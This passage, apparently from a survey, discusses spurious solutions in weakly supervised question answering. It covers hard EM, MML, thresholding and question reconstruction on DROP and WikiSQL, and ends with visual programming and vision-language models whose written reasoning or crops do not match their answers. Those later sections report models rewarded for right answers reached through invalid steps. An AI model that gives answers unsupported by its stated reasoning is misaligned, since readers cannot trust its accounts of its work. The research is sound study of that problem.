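If the model trained only on the Bironas question, 41 − 37 would remain the equation it rates most likely. But the same parameters have to work for almost 47,000 questions, and most methods that reach the right number by coincidence on one question don't work on the others.

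The equation 41 − 37 gives the right number because one touchdown pass happened to be four yards longer than one of the field goals. In another game, subtracting the length of a field goal from that of a touchdown pass would usually give a wrong number, so the solution set wouldn't include that equation. Subtracting the length of one kicker's longest field goal from that of the other's gives the right number in every game.

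Suppose there are 100 questions of this kind, and the touchdown-pass equation happens to give the right number for five of them. Hard EM might choose that equation for all five, but it can't do so for the other 95. Some of those 95 have other spurious solutions, but these follow different patterns. The updates that favour the correct pattern add up, and the model learns to use field goals when a question asks about field goals. This raises the probability of 40 − 36 in the Bironas question too. Once 40 − 36 becomes more probable than 41 − 37, hard EM starts to reinforce it.

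Questions with only one solution help at the start of training. The MML and hard EM losses are the same for these questions, and if the solution is correct, it trains the model as well as an annotator's label would.

Hard EM relies on spurious solutions being less regular than correct ones. If the same wrong pattern gives the right number for many questions, training on those questions reinforces it, and hard EM can settle on it, as the next section describes.

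Min and colleagues report several results that fit this account. They grouped test questions from DROP and WikiSQL, a dataset of questions about tables, by the size of their solution sets. Hard EM and MML performed about equally on questions whose sets held at most one solution, and hard EM's advantage grew with the number of solutions. They also trained models on five groups of 10,000 WikiSQL questions, averaging 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 solutions per question. Hard EM did better than MML on all five, and its lead was larger in the groups averaging more than three solutions.

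In another test, the researchers added worse candidates to the solution sets of NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about summaries of stories. The average set grew from 4.3 to 7.1 solutions. The MML model's score fell from 56.1 to 51.1, while the hard EM model's fell only from 58.8 to 58.0.

### Results on DROP and other datasets

On DROP, Min and colleagues used only the questions with numeric answers. They measured exact match, the percentage of answers that are exactly right, on the development set. They tried two base models: one built on BERT, and QANet, the reading network that Dua and colleagues had adapted for DROP. The table also gives their test results on the other datasets:

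| Dataset and measure | A solution is | First solution | MML | Hard EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric DROP with BERT, exact match | an equation | 42.9 | 39.7 | 52.8 |
| Numeric DROP with QANet, exact match | an equation or a count | 36.1 | 43.8 | 45.0 |
| TriviaQA, F1 | a text span | 64.9 | 65.5 | 67.1 |
| NarrativeQA, ROUGE-L (word overlap) | a text span | 57.4 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| TriviaQA-open, exact match | a text span | 48.1 | 47.4 | 50.9 |
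| Natural Questions-open, exact match | a text span | 23.6 | 25.8 | 28.1 |
| WikiSQL, accuracy | a database query | – | 70.5 | 83.9 |

Hard EM scored highest in every row, but its advantage on DROP depended heavily on the base model. It beat MML by 13.1 points with BERT and by 1.2 with QANet. The QANet gain is below the range of 2 to 10 points reported in the paper's abstract. Min and colleagues give no results for repeated training runs, and chance differences between runs could explain the QANet gain.

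Much of the large gain with BERT reflects a poor result for MML. MML scored 4.1 points lower with BERT than with QANet, despite BERT's pretraining. The simple first-solution method beat MML with BERT but lost to it by 7.7 points with QANet. Both models can add and subtract, but only the QANet version can count and only the BERT version can handle percentages, so Min and colleagues warn against comparing the two models' scores directly. They don't explain why MML did so badly with BERT.

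A later replication suggests that the large gain wasn't specific to their BERT model. Shao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Mutual Information Maximization Approach for the Spurious Solution Problem*, trained a different model on DROP with both methods. This model generates small programs that can also count and sort. On numeric answers, its F1 was 55.6 with MML and 68.7 with hard EM, again a difference of 13.1 points. On answers that are a single stretch of text, the difference was only 3.7 points.

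In the text datasets, the spurious solutions are mentions of the right answer in irrelevant places. One TriviaQA question is "Which composer did pianist Clara Wieck marry in 1840?" The passage names Robert Schumann six times, but only one mention describes him as her husband. Training on any of the other five teaches the model to select mentions that don't answer the question.

WikiSQL had the largest solution sets, with an average of 346 queries and a median of 5. Hard EM brought the model's accuracy to 83.9%, close to the 86.2% that the same base model reached with annotated queries. Listing the solutions in advance may have helped. A 2018 version of hard EM that searched for solutions during training scored 70.2% on the development set, compared with 84.4% for the new version, but it used an earlier parser.

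### Softening the early choices

At the start of training, the model's probabilities contain little information about which equation is correct, and hard EM would strengthen whichever one happens to lead. Min and colleagues therefore used annealing, which in their case means starting with MML and gradually replacing it with hard EM. At training step t, the probability of using hard EM is

min(t/τ, 1)

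where τ sets the length of the transition. If τ is 10,000, about a quarter of the updates around step 2,500 use hard EM, and all updates from step 10,000 onwards do.

The paper reverses this formula, giving min(t/τ, 1) as the probability of using MML, so training would begin with hard EM and end with MML alone. That would defeat the stated purpose, which is to stop the model from locking in its early decisions. In the slides for their conference talk, Min and colleagues plot the schedule with the labels "Start with MML" and "Mostly Hard EM later". The formula in the paper is therefore probably a mistake.

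The scores also make the printed version unlikely. With τ at 10,000, the model would train only with MML from step 10,000 onwards, and the published examples follow training up to step 32,000. Such a model would probably have scored closer to the 39.7 of pure MML than to the 52.3 of hard EM without annealing, but the annealed model scored 52.8.

Older forms of annealed EM move more smoothly from MML to hard EM. They weight each solution in proportion to P(z)^(1/T), where T is a temperature. For the example probabilities of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01, a temperature of 1 gives the MML weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and a temperature of 0.5 gives about 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. As *Truncated Variational Expectation Maximization* explains, high temperatures make the weights more equal, and hard EM is the limit as the temperature approaches zero. Min and colleagues switch between MML and hard EM at random instead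 of using intermediate temperatures.

On DROP, annealing made little difference:

| Length of transition (τ) | Exact match on numeric DROP with BERT |
|---|---|
| No annealing | 52.3 |
| 5,000 steps | 52.0 |
| 10,000 steps | 52.8 |
| 20,000 steps | 51.7 |

The best annealing schedule scored half a point higher than no annealing, and the other two scored lower. Min and colleagues use the best schedule in their main results and appear to have chosen it using the same development questions, which slightly favours annealing. For QANet and WikiSQL, they report only results without annealing.

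Annealing seems to have mattered much more on NarrativeQA. Hard EM without annealing scored 55.8 on the development set, the same as MML, and annealing over 20,000 steps raised this to 58.1. The paper labels these figures as TriviaQA, but the scores and the chosen value of τ match its NarrativeQA results. If the figures are for NarrativeQA, hard EM's whole advantage over MML on that dataset depended on annealing.

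### Two questions followed through training

Min and colleagues saved the model's probabilities at several points in training and published two examples from DROP. In the Bironas question, the solutions started with small, roughly equal probabilities. According to the conference slides, the correct equation 40 − 36 ranked first in the solution set from early in training.

The model's predictions at test time were less stable, because the model can then choose equations outside the set. It predicted 40 − 36 after 8,000 training steps, 37 − 36 after 16,000, and 40 − 36 again after 32,000. The second equation uses one of Bironas's field goals, but not the longest. Min and colleagues call this an understandable mistake.

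In the second example, the question asks how many sports at a regional games were not Olympic sports but featured in the Asian Games. According to the passage, 24 of the 34 sports are Olympic and the rest feature in the Asian Games, so the correct equation is 34 − 24 = 10. The passage also mentions room for eight more sports and the inclusion of two traditional ones, so 8 + 2 gives the right number but is a spurious solution. Another spurious solution is the number 10 on its own, taken from a date in the passage.

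| Training steps | Hard EM: top of solution set | Hard EM: prediction | MML: top of solution set | MML: prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 + 2 | 10 + 2 | 8 + 2 | 10 + 2 |
| 2,000 | 34 − 24 | 30 − 24 | 8 + 2 | 8 + 2 |
| 4,000 | 34 − 24 | 34 + 24 | 8 + 2 | 24 + 5 |
| 8,000 | 34 − 24 | 34 + 24 | 8 + 2 | 24 + 5 |
| 16,000 | 34 − 24 | 34 − 24 | 34 − 24 | 34 − 24 |
| 32,000 | 34 − 24 | 34 − 24 | 34 − 24 | 24 + 5 |

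Here the spurious equation, 8 + 2, led at first under both methods. With hard EM, the correct equation overtook it between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Training on this question alone would have strengthened 8 + 2, so the change probably came from what the model learned on other questions.

The MML model also came to rank 34 − 24 above the other solutions, but not until step 16,000. At step 2,000, it gave the right answer, 10, by adding 8 and 2. At step 32,000, it predicted 24 + 5, which gives 29, because the correct equation had the highest probability in the solution set but not in the whole search space.

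The researchers chose which examples to publish, so these two show what may happen in training but not how often it does.

### Did the model use the right equation?

Min and colleagues compared the two methods across the dataset by measuring sparsity, the percentage of solutions in a set whose probability is below a small threshold. With a threshold of one in a thousand, sparsity was 59% for hard EM and 36% for MML. With a threshold of one in ten thousand, it was 54% for hard EM and 17% for MML.

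Hard EM therefore gave many more of the solutions almost no probability, as expected, since it trains on only one at a time. But sparsity doesn't measure correctness, because a model that put all its probability on 41 − 37 would be just as sparse as one that put it all on 40 − 36. Sparsity also rises if the model gives the whole solution set a low probability and predicts a wrong number.

Min and colleagues checked 50 DROP development examples by hand and found that 92% of the hard EM model's right answers came from the correct equation. If all 50 examples had right answers, that is 46 out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval of about 81% to 97%, so the true share of right answers that came from spurious equations could be as low as 3% or as high as 19%. They report no such check for the MML model, so the figure doesn't show that hard EM gets a larger share of its right answers from correct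 equations than MML does.

WikiSQL allows a larger check because it includes annotated queries. The hard EM model answered 7,110 of 8,421 development questions correctly, and for 6,296 of these (88.5%) its query exactly matched the annotated one. Some of the other queries were also valid. For example, two queries may count different columns of the same table and get the same number. In another case, the annotated query was wrong. But some were spurious, such as a query for the name of a battleship that checked the date of the battle but not the type of ship.

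A correct equation also shows less about how the model got its answer than a correct module program with faithful outputs. Fixed code computes the answer, so 40 − 36 accurately records the last step of the calculation. But it doesn't show whether the model compared all four of Bironas's field goals to find the longest or picked the 40 for some other reason. In a module network, the output of `find[field goal]` should show which field goals the model considered.

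## When does hard EM settle on spurious solutions, and what works better?

Hard EM can recover from an early mistake if the right kind of calculation gives the correct answer to more questions than any wrong kind. But if a wrong kind also gives the correct answer to many questions, or if the solution set doesn't contain the correct solution, the model can become very confident in a spurious solution, and nothing in the hard EM loss corrects it.

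### Wrong solutions that keep working

Shao and colleagues discuss the DROP question "How many yards was Sebastian Janikowski's longest field goal?" The passage reports his field goals of 31, 36, 22 and 49 yards, so the correct solution is max{31, 36, 22, 49} = 49. Copying 49 from the passage or computing max{49, 31} also gives the right answer.

These solutions are harder to get rid of than 41 − 37 in the Bironas example, which fails on most similar questions. Copying can work on every question about a longest field goal, because the passage always contains the number, so other questions of this kind provide no evidence against it. The model still has to identify the longest field goal, but it makes the comparison inside the network instead of showing it in the solution.

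Short solutions also have an advantage in models that write a solution one piece at a time, because they multiply the probabilities of the pieces. Suppose a model selects each number with probability 0.9. Ignoring the other pieces, copying 49 has probability 0.9, while listing all four field goals has probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Hard EM would then train on the copied number and widen the gap.

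### When the correct solution is missing

In the Janikowski example, the solution set didn't contain the correct solution, so no method of choosing from the set could have found it. Shao and colleagues used sets in which max and min could compare at most two numbers. Their own method produced max{49, 36}, and a variant of hard EM produced max{49, 31}. Each gave the right answer but left out two of the four field goals, like a `find` module that marks only some of the objects. They suspect that the incomplete sets caused this.

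Chen, Liang and colleagues, in *Neural Symbolic Reader* (2020), had built these sets to train a model called NeRd. NeRd encodes the question and passage as contextualized representations, then generates a program, which is run by fixed code. For a question about the shortest touchdown pass in a game with passes of 1 and 16 yards, the program selected both numbers and took the minimum, so a person can see which numbers it compared.

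Chen (2022), in *Learning-Based Program Synthesis*, describes how the researchers assembled the sets. For arithmetic, they tried every sum and difference of up to three numbers. This gave at least one program for over 95% of the training questions with numeric answers. On average, 9.8 programs returned the right number for an arithmetic question, but usually only one of them was correct.

Counting programs are much harder to list because they can use any stretch of text. A 200-word passage has 200 × 201 / 2 = 20,100 stretches and about 202 million pairs of them. The researchers therefore made new counting questions from existing ones. For instance, they changed "What areas have a Muslim population of more than 50000 people?" to "How many areas…". The answer to the original question lists the areas, so the new program only has to count them. For sorting questions, they paired each name in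 the passage with a nearby number and kept the programs that returned the right answer.

NeRd also generated new programs during training, and the researchers added them to the solution sets if they gave the right answer. This can supply a missing correct program, but it can also add spurious ones. Shao and colleagues kept their sets fixed, so a question such as "How many touchdowns did Brady throw?" could lack a correct solution throughout training.

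Some solution sets contain no correct solution because the annotated answer is wrong. If the annotation gives 7 touchdowns and the true number is 6, every program that returns 7 is spurious. Hard EM still selects one of these programs and trains on it, however low a probability the model assigns it.

### Training only on confident solutions

To avoid this, Chen and colleagues trained on a question only if its most probable program was above a threshold, which they lowered over time. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Symbolic Reader*, a patent application for the same system, give example settings in which the threshold starts at 0.5 and halves after each round:

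threshold = 0.5 × 0.5^T

where T is the number of completed rounds. A question whose best program has a probability of 0.1 would join the training in the fourth round, when the threshold is 0.0625. The first round also includes every question with only one program, whatever its probability.

The model therefore learns from the less ambiguous questions first and chooses among programs for the more ambiguous ones later. If a question has a wrong annotation, its programs are likely to conflict with what the model has learned from other questions, so their probabilities should stay low and the question should stay out of training for longer. Chen reports that most of the discarded examples did have wrong annotations. But a threshold can't remove a spurious program that the model is confident about.

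NeRd's best F1 on the DROP development set was 77.46 with hard EM and 83.42 with the threshold. It scored 67.98 when trained on every program that gave the right answer.

When Shao and colleagues trained their own version of NeRd, thresholding raised F1 by only about half a point, from 71.88 to 72.35, compared with six points in the original work. They used a smaller pretrained network and less training data, and they didn't add new programs during training. Chen's figures are also the best results for each method, whereas ten runs with the threshold averaged 81.85. It isn't clear which of these differences matters most.

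A second dataset, MathQA, has about 37,000 mathematics questions with annotated programs. NeRd wrote exactly the right program for 79.7% of test questions after training on all the annotations, and for 56.5% after starting with 20% of them. In the second case, the researchers added a newly found program only if it exactly matched the hidden annotation, so no spurious program could enter the training data. This result therefore doesn't show that adding programs is safe when only the answers are known.

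### Recovering the question from the solution

Thresholding still relies on the model's own confidence. Shao and colleagues added a second model to reconstruct the question from a solution. In the Bironas example, 40 and 36 come from sentences about field goals by Bironas and Carney, the two players in the question, while 41 comes from a touchdown pass between two other players. The question should therefore be easier to recover from 40 − 36 than from 41 − 37.

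Their method starts from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let d be the passage, q the question, a the answer and z a solution from the solution set. Then

I(q, a; z | d) = H(q, a | d) − H(q, a | d, z)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the question and answer for someone who has read only the passage. The second is the uncertainty that remains once they also know the solution. The answering model can change only the second term, through the solutions it chooses, so maximizing mutual information means maximizing the average of

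log P(q, a | d, z)

Computing this probability exactly isn't feasible, so Shao and colleagues approximate it with R(q | d, z), the probability that the second model, called the question reconstructor, gives to the question. The answer drops out because every solution in the set gives the right answer. The expression then splits into two parts:

log P(q, a | d, z) = log R(q | d, z) + log [P(q, a | d, z) / R(q | d, z)]

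The last term measures the error of the approximation, and training the reconstructor reduces its average. Training the answering model raises the average of log R by making solutions that fit the question more probable. In practice, each training cycle has three steps:

1. Sample a solution from the set in proportion to the answering model's probabilities, and train the reconstructor to produce the question from the passage and that solution.
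2. Use the reconstructor to compute the probability of the real question given each solution in the set.
3. Train the answering model on the solution with the highest of these probabilities, as if an annotator had marked it correct.

Suppose the answering model gives 41 − 37 a probability of 0.05 and 40 − 36 a probability of 0.04. Hard EM would train on 41 − 37. But if the reconstructor gives the question a probability of 10⁻¹² given 41 − 37 and 10⁻⁹ given 40 − 36, the new method trains on 40 − 36.

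The reconstructor can make mistakes too, because it learns partly from spurious solutions. The method depends on correct solutions sharing more with their questions than spurious ones do. Copying 49 in the Janikowski example is a difficult case because the sentence containing that number mentions both Janikowski and a field goal. A solution that uses max has an advantage because it also points to the word "longest".

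Shao and colleagues use the reconstructor for only part of training, in effect to give hard EM a better starting point. On DROP, they switched to ordinary hard EM after the first of 20 passes through the data. They had noticed on WikiSQL that, after enough training, the answering model chose better solutions than the reconstructor did.

### Two identical numbers in one passage

The reconstructor's input must specify where in the passage a number comes from. One DROP question asks for the length of the shortest touchdown pass, and the answer is 2 yards. The passage mentions a "Week 2 home opener" and later a "2-yard pass to Bubba Franks". If the reconstructor received only the passage and the digit 2, its input would be the same for both solutions, so it would assign the question the same probability in each case.

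Shao and colleagues therefore replace the number in the solution with a placeholder whose vector comes only from the contextualized representation of the chosen mention. The vector for the first 2 then carries information about the week, and the vector for the other 2 carries information about the pass. They also block attention between the passage and the rest of the solution to keep the two representations separate. In module networks, context can let one module perform another's task, but here it distinguishes the correct solution from the spurious one.

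After training, thresholded hard EM selected the 2 from "Week 2", and the new method returned min{2} with the 2 from the pass. Shao and colleagues mark min{2} as correct, although the passage also describes a 26-yard touchdown pass and the full comparison would be min{2, 26}. Their standard of correctness is therefore more lenient than module-wise faithfulness, which would require `find` to mark both passes.

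### Results on DROP

The researchers trained the same version of NeRd with each method and tested it on DROP's public development set:

| Training method | All answers, F1 | Numbers | One span | Several spans | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MML | 62.30 | 55.58 | 75.51 | 66.01 | 49.05 |
| Hard EM | 71.88 | 68.70 | 79.25 | 69.63 | 56.87 |
| Thresholded hard EM | 72.35 | 69.39 | 79.79 | 66.38 | 58.75 |
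| Question reconstruction | 72.92 | 70.27 | 79.32 | 70.42 | 57.47 |

Question reconstruction had the highest overall score, with a statistically significant lead over each of the other methods. But it led hard EM by only about one point, compared with a gap of almost ten points between hard EM and MML. Thresholded hard EM did better on single spans and dates.

Results depend heavily on how the reconstructor is used. An older method uses the reconstruction probability as a reward in reinforcement learning, rather than to select a solution from the set. Shao and colleagues applied this method to a model already trained with thresholded hard EM, which had an F1 of 72.35. F1 first fell to 67.93 in a stage that trained equally on all the solutions the model found with the right answer. It then fell to 36.28 after 1,000 steps with the reward, despite their attempts to stabilize training.

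### Same answer, different solution

Since F1 counts only answers, the researchers also inspected the solutions by hand. They sampled 50 DROP questions that hard EM, thresholded hard EM and question reconstruction had all answered correctly but with different solutions:

| Training method | Correct solution |
|---|---|
| Hard EM | 10% |
| Thresholded hard EM | 30% |
| Question reconstruction | 58% |

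These shares correspond to 5, 15 and 29 questions. If each question had at most one correct solution among the three, the lead over hard EM is far too large to be due to chance. The lead over thresholded hard EM is less certain, because two equally good methods would differ by that much about one time in 20.

In another sample of 50 questions that question reconstruction answered correctly, its solution was correct for 92%. The lower figure of 58% comes from questions where the methods disagreed, which are likely to be the ambiguous ones. A large gap between methods on those questions can be a small gap overall. In an invented example, question reconstruction answers 1,000 questions correctly, and the three methods disagree on 100 of them. It has the correct solution for 58 of those 100 and for 862 of the other 900, or 92% overall. If hard EM has the same solutions for the 900 but only 10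 correct ones for the 100, its total is 872, or about 87%.

Min and colleagues used ordinary hard EM and also found that 92% of the solutions in their sample were correct. The models and solution sets were different, so the two figures don't show that the methods are equally good. At that rate, a random sample of 50 right answers contains too few errors to compare training methods well.

### The largest solution sets

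For a harder test, Shao and colleagues selected the 10,000 WikiSQL training questions with the most solutions. These questions averaged 1,554.6 queries that returned the right answer, compared with 315.4 in the full training set. They checked both the queries and the answers against WikiSQL's annotations.

After training on the selected questions, both versions of hard EM produced the exact annotated query for less than 14% of questions, although their answer accuracy stayed far higher. The thresholded version did better than the other version with the full training set but worse with the selected questions. Part of the decline is probably due to having less data, since the full training set has 56,355 questions.

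An example from Min and colleagues may help explain the gap between queries and answers. The question is which player was a guard for Toronto in 1996–97. The correct query selects the player's name, and a spurious one selects the alphabetically last name among the matching rows. If only one row matches, both return John Long. The spurious query would also give the right answer to any other question with a single matching row, so answers to such questions can't show that it is wrong.

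Question reconstruction did much better on exact queries, but the result depended on the reconstructor:

| Question reconstructor | Exact queries | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Small network without pretraining | 24.9% | 67.5% |
| Small network pretrained to repair damaged questions | 48.5% | 68.4% |
| BART | 45.6% | 68.4% |

Pretraining the small network almost doubled its share of exact queries but raised answer accuracy by less than one point, so comparing only answers would have missed nearly all of the improvement. Exact matching misses some valid queries, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

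To test whether hard EM recovers with more training, the researchers also had models trained on the selected questions pick the annotated query from at most ten candidates. With hard EM, accuracy was 61.3% after two passes through the training data and 61.7% after ten. With question reconstruction, it rose from 79.7% to 87.4%. Hard EM had apparently settled on its choices early. BART also had this problem when the researchers trained it with hard EM to write queries, so the improvement doesn't come just from using BART.

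Earlier results from Min and colleagues seem more favourable to hard EM because its lead over MML was larger in WikiSQL groups with more solutions. But a method can beat MML and still choose mostly spurious queries, and hard EM doesn't always beat MML. Shao and colleagues tested both on WebQuestions, where each mention of the answer in retrieved Wikipedia text counts as a solution and the average question has 52.1 solutions. Hard EM scored 24.2 F1, MML 25.0 and question reconstruction 27.2.

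### Rewarding programs for the right number

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a complete list of solutions, because the model can try programs and receive a reward when they work. Saha, Joty and Hoi (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Module Networks for Numerical Reasoning*, used this approach for DROP questions with numeric answers, without gold programs or module outputs.

A grammar parser first divides the question into phrases. Neural modules link each phrase to numbers and dates in the passage, then choose an operation, such as max or difference, and the numbers to use. Fixed code carries out the operation. Each question has about 12,000 possible choices on average. The reward is +1 if the result matches the answer and −1 otherwise, so a spurious choice gets the same reward as a correct one.

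Training weights each choice by its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. If S is the total probability of all the choices that give the right number, the average reward is 2S − 1. A choice z that gives the right number therefore has the weight

P(z) × [1 − (2S − 1)] = 2P(z)(1 − S)

For the earlier probabilities of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01, the weights are 0.09, 0.072 and 0.018. They have the same 5:4:1 ratio as the MML weights, so the reward doesn't favour the correct equation. But they sum to only 0.18, while the MML weights sum to 1, so a question has little effect on training when the model assigns every solution a low probability. Chen and colleagues based their threshold on this property because it limits the damage from questions with no correct solution.

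It also makes learning slow at the start, when nearly every solution is improbable. Saha and colleagues therefore began with a form of hard EM and switched to reinforcement learning after several passes through the data, after which accuracy jumped. The final model answered 51.0% of the numeric questions correctly, compared with 42.3% for GenBERT, a language model that writes the answer digit by digit. The module network of Gupta and colleagues scored 58.1% with every kind of auxiliary supervision, but between 11.7% and 18.5% when at least one kind was missing.

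The right number was among the model's ten most probable choices much more often, for 72.3% of questions. Many errors were therefore ranking errors, which a better way of choosing among candidates might correct. Soft-PNet, for example, ranks its candidates with the help of labelled examples, which provide information about meaning that a reward for the right number does not.

Saha and colleagues evaluated each module by checking whether its choice led to the right answer. This measure can't detect spurious solutions, because a module that selects 41 and 37 in the Bironas example gets the same credit as one that selects 40 and 36.

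## Does the problem persist when language models write the steps?

Two newer kinds of system also produce steps that people can read. In visual programming, a language model writes a program, and separately trained vision models carry out its steps. Reasoning models write their steps as ordinary text, and developers often train them by rewarding right final answers. Both kinds of system still sometimes reach right answers through wrong steps, though not always for the same reason as module networks.

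### Programs that call ready-made vision models

In *Visual Programming*, Gupta and Kembhavi (2022) showed the language model GPT-3 a few questions with hand-written programs and had it write programs for new questions. Their system, VisProg, has 20 modules, including an object detector, cropping functions and a model that answers simple questions about a picture. To work out whether a small truck is to the left or right of some people in helmets, VisProg locates the people, crops the picture to one side of them and checks whether the truck is there. *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) describes a similar system that writes its programs in Python. Neither system trains the language model or the vision models any further.

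The final answer isn't used to train the detector, so the detector can't drift as `find` did when it learned to return only black dogs. The detector also receives only the words that the program passes to it, so a search for "dogs" can't be influenced by "black" elsewhere in the question. The language model can still merge two steps by passing "black dogs" to the detector, but a reader can see this in the program.

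Leaving the modules untrained on the task reduced accuracy. VisProg judged 62.4% of NLVR2 sentences correctly, compared with 76.3% for a conventional model trained on that dataset. On a sample of GQA questions, it scored 50.5%, slightly above the 47.8% scored by the question-answering model it uses as a module.

### Wrong programs with right answers

A module that hasn't drifted can still perform its task badly. Khan, BG and colleagues (2024) note in *Self-Training Large Language Models for Improved Visual Program Synthesis With Visual Reinforcement* that a detector may find a "white mug" but struggle with a "microwaveable mug". *VIRO* (2026) describes how a detector's false positives pass through later steps and corrupt the result. The program itself may also be wrong.

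Studies disagree about whether more errors come from the programs or from the vision models they call. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *VDebugger*, attributed 58% of errors in a preliminary evaluation to program logic. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, inspected 100 VisProg examples from each of three datasets and found very few incorrect programs; most errors came from the vision models. They generated the programs with DeepSeek-V3, a much newer language model than GPT-3, which may explain part of the difference.

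Those counts concern wrong answers. In *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming*, Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had people check 100 programs that had returned the right answers to GQA questions. CodeLlama-7B, a small open language model, had written the programs, and 33% of them were incorrect. The paper's introduction gives 33% as the share of correct programs, but this must be a slip, because it also states that 70% of the incorrect programs, or 23% of the total, needed major rewriting, and 70% of 33 is 23. With a sample of 100, the true share of incorrect programs could be from about 25% to 43%.

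In an example from Khan and colleagues' 2024 paper, a question asks about an empty plastic basket, but the program never checks whether the basket is plastic. It still gives the right answer whenever the empty basket in the picture is plastic. A picture of an empty wicker basket would expose the mistake, just as a question about all the dogs exposes a `find` module that returns only black ones.

Panagopoulou and colleagues generate such tests automatically. A language model writes descriptions of pictures and the expected answers, and an image generator produces the pictures. The system runs several candidate programs on them and keeps the one that passes the most tests. This produced 40% fewer programs that were right for the wrong reasons. The tests can be unreliable because a generated picture may not match its description, or a vision model's mistake may make a correct program fail.

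### What happens when answers train the system again

VisReP, the method in Khan and colleagues' 2024 paper, samples programs from a language model for about 10,000 GQA questions, keeps those that return the right answer and trains the model on them. It then repeats the process with the improved model. As with the solution sets for DROP, a spurious program can enter the training data if it returns the right answer.

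The first round of training improved accuracy, but further rounds made it worse. The researchers blame flawed programs that were rewarded for reaching the right answer. They identified the question types where training accuracy was falling, wrote one correct program for each, and gave these to the model as examples in later rounds. Training then became stable, and accuracy on GQA rose from 50.0% to 59.2%. They didn't count flawed programs before and after adding these examples, so the evidence for their explanation is that the human corrections solved the problem.

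Wan and colleagues train the vision models instead. VisProg normally takes the detector's best box and discards the rest, which blocks backpropagation. Their method keeps all the candidate boxes and their probabilities. The probability of an answer to one step is then

Pr(answer) = Σₖ Pr(answer | crop k) × Pr(crop k)

where crop k is the part of the picture inside the detector's k-th box. The final answer can now correct both the detector and the question-answering model. With a model called BLIP answering the questions, accuracy rose from 51.0% to 54.7% on GQA and from 73.6% to 81.2% on NLVR2.

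This brings back the condition that allowed modules to drift. One of their examples asks whether a laptop or a chair is made of plastic. Before training, the question-answering model gave "yes" a probability of 0.30 for the laptop. Suppose it gave 0.10 for the chair. The program combines them as

1 − (1 − 0.30) × (1 − 0.10) = 0.37

If the label is "yes", raising either the laptop's probability or the chair's to 0.99 brings the result to about 0.99, so the label doesn't indicate which object is plastic. In the published example, training corrected the answer about the laptop, but the researchers didn't score the steps behind right answers across the dataset.

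In one test, they scrambled half of the training programs by replacing modules or their inputs at random. The trained system still scored 53.6% on GQA and 77.8% on NLVR2, well above the untrained system. The modules may have learned enough from the intact programs to explain this, but the result shows that accuracy can rise even when some programs give the modules the wrong task.

Several features of the method probably limit drift. The vision models are already trained for their tasks, further training changes only a few layers of BLIP, and BLIP receives a cropped picture and a simple question instead of the full ones. In a separate test with a newer question-answering model, training on GQA with programs also raised accuracy on another dataset, Open Images, by 4.1 points, compared with 1.7 points for ordinary training without programs. This suggests the modules learned something reusable,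 though it is indirect evidence about their faithfulness.

Developers can also reward the intermediate results. *Visual Set Program Synthesizer* points out that a reward based on answers gives zero both to a program with a small flaw and to one that is completely wrong. Its training method, CASTER, splits each program into sub-programs and bases the reward on what they return.

### Zooming in without using the result

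More recent vision-language models combine the two approaches by writing out their reasoning and calling tools to crop and enlarge parts of a picture as they go. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the crops showed what the question was about. They used V\*, a benchmark of questions about small objects in large pictures, and had GPT-4o judge the crops. When the model DeepEyes answered correctly, at least one of its crops contained the target only 57% of the time. For Pixel-Reasoner, the figure was 43%.

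A model can answer correctly after a useless crop because it still has the full image, much as the Layer-count module could count objects without relying on `find`. Some training methods add a reward for using tools, but *FaithEyes* (2026) notes that many of them give it whenever the model calls a tool and answers correctly, so useful and useless crops receive the same reward.

Hou and colleagues trained their own model, CodeV, with a reward for the crops themselves. A second model received the question and the crop, but not CodeV's reasoning, and judged whether the crop helped answer the question. CodeV produced relevant crops about 1.3 to 2 times as often as the other models that regularly used tools, without losing accuracy.

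A relevant crop is useful only if the model reads it correctly. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, replaced each model's first crop with one that contained the target or a random one that did not. They then checked whether the model's next statement matched the new crop:

| Model | Reported an absent target as visible | Reported a visible target as absent | Correct overall |
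|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% | 50.0% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% | 70.8% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% | 55.2% |
| FaithTwI (their model) | 2.2% | 8.7% | 94.5% |

DeepEyes's output described the target as visible almost regardless of what the crop showed, while CodeV's output usually described it as missing. CodeV's reward had improved where the model cropped but did not constrain how the model used the crop.

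Zhao and colleagues also repeated DeepEyes' training and tested the model at several stages. Its accuracy on V\* without tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while the share of irrelevant crops in which it reported seeing the target rose from 51.7% to 100%. The researchers suspect that as the model learned to answer from the whole picture, fewer training questions required it to use the crops.

The researchers address this by training only on questions where supplying the correct crop raises the current model's accuracy by a set amount, and they repeat this check as the model improves. For example, a question is useful if the model gets it right 40% of the time from the whole picture and 90% with the crop. Once the model reaches 88% without the crop, the crop adds too little and the question is dropped. FaithTwI's accuracy on V\* was 90.1%, compared with 78.5% for the model it started from. The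 researchers also trained it on pictures in which they had hidden the target, where the correct response was that the question had no answer. These pictures may account for part of the improvement in reading crops.

### Written reasoning and the final answer

The accuracies in earlier sections don't indicate what current models can do. TbD-net had nearly solved CLEVR by 2018, and the arithmetic in DROP is far easier than the problems in AIME and HMMT, two mathematics competitions. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading language models were close to the maximum score on both competitions by late 2025, but that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs.

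A reward for the final answer leaves the written steps undetermined, just as end-task supervision does with module outputs.

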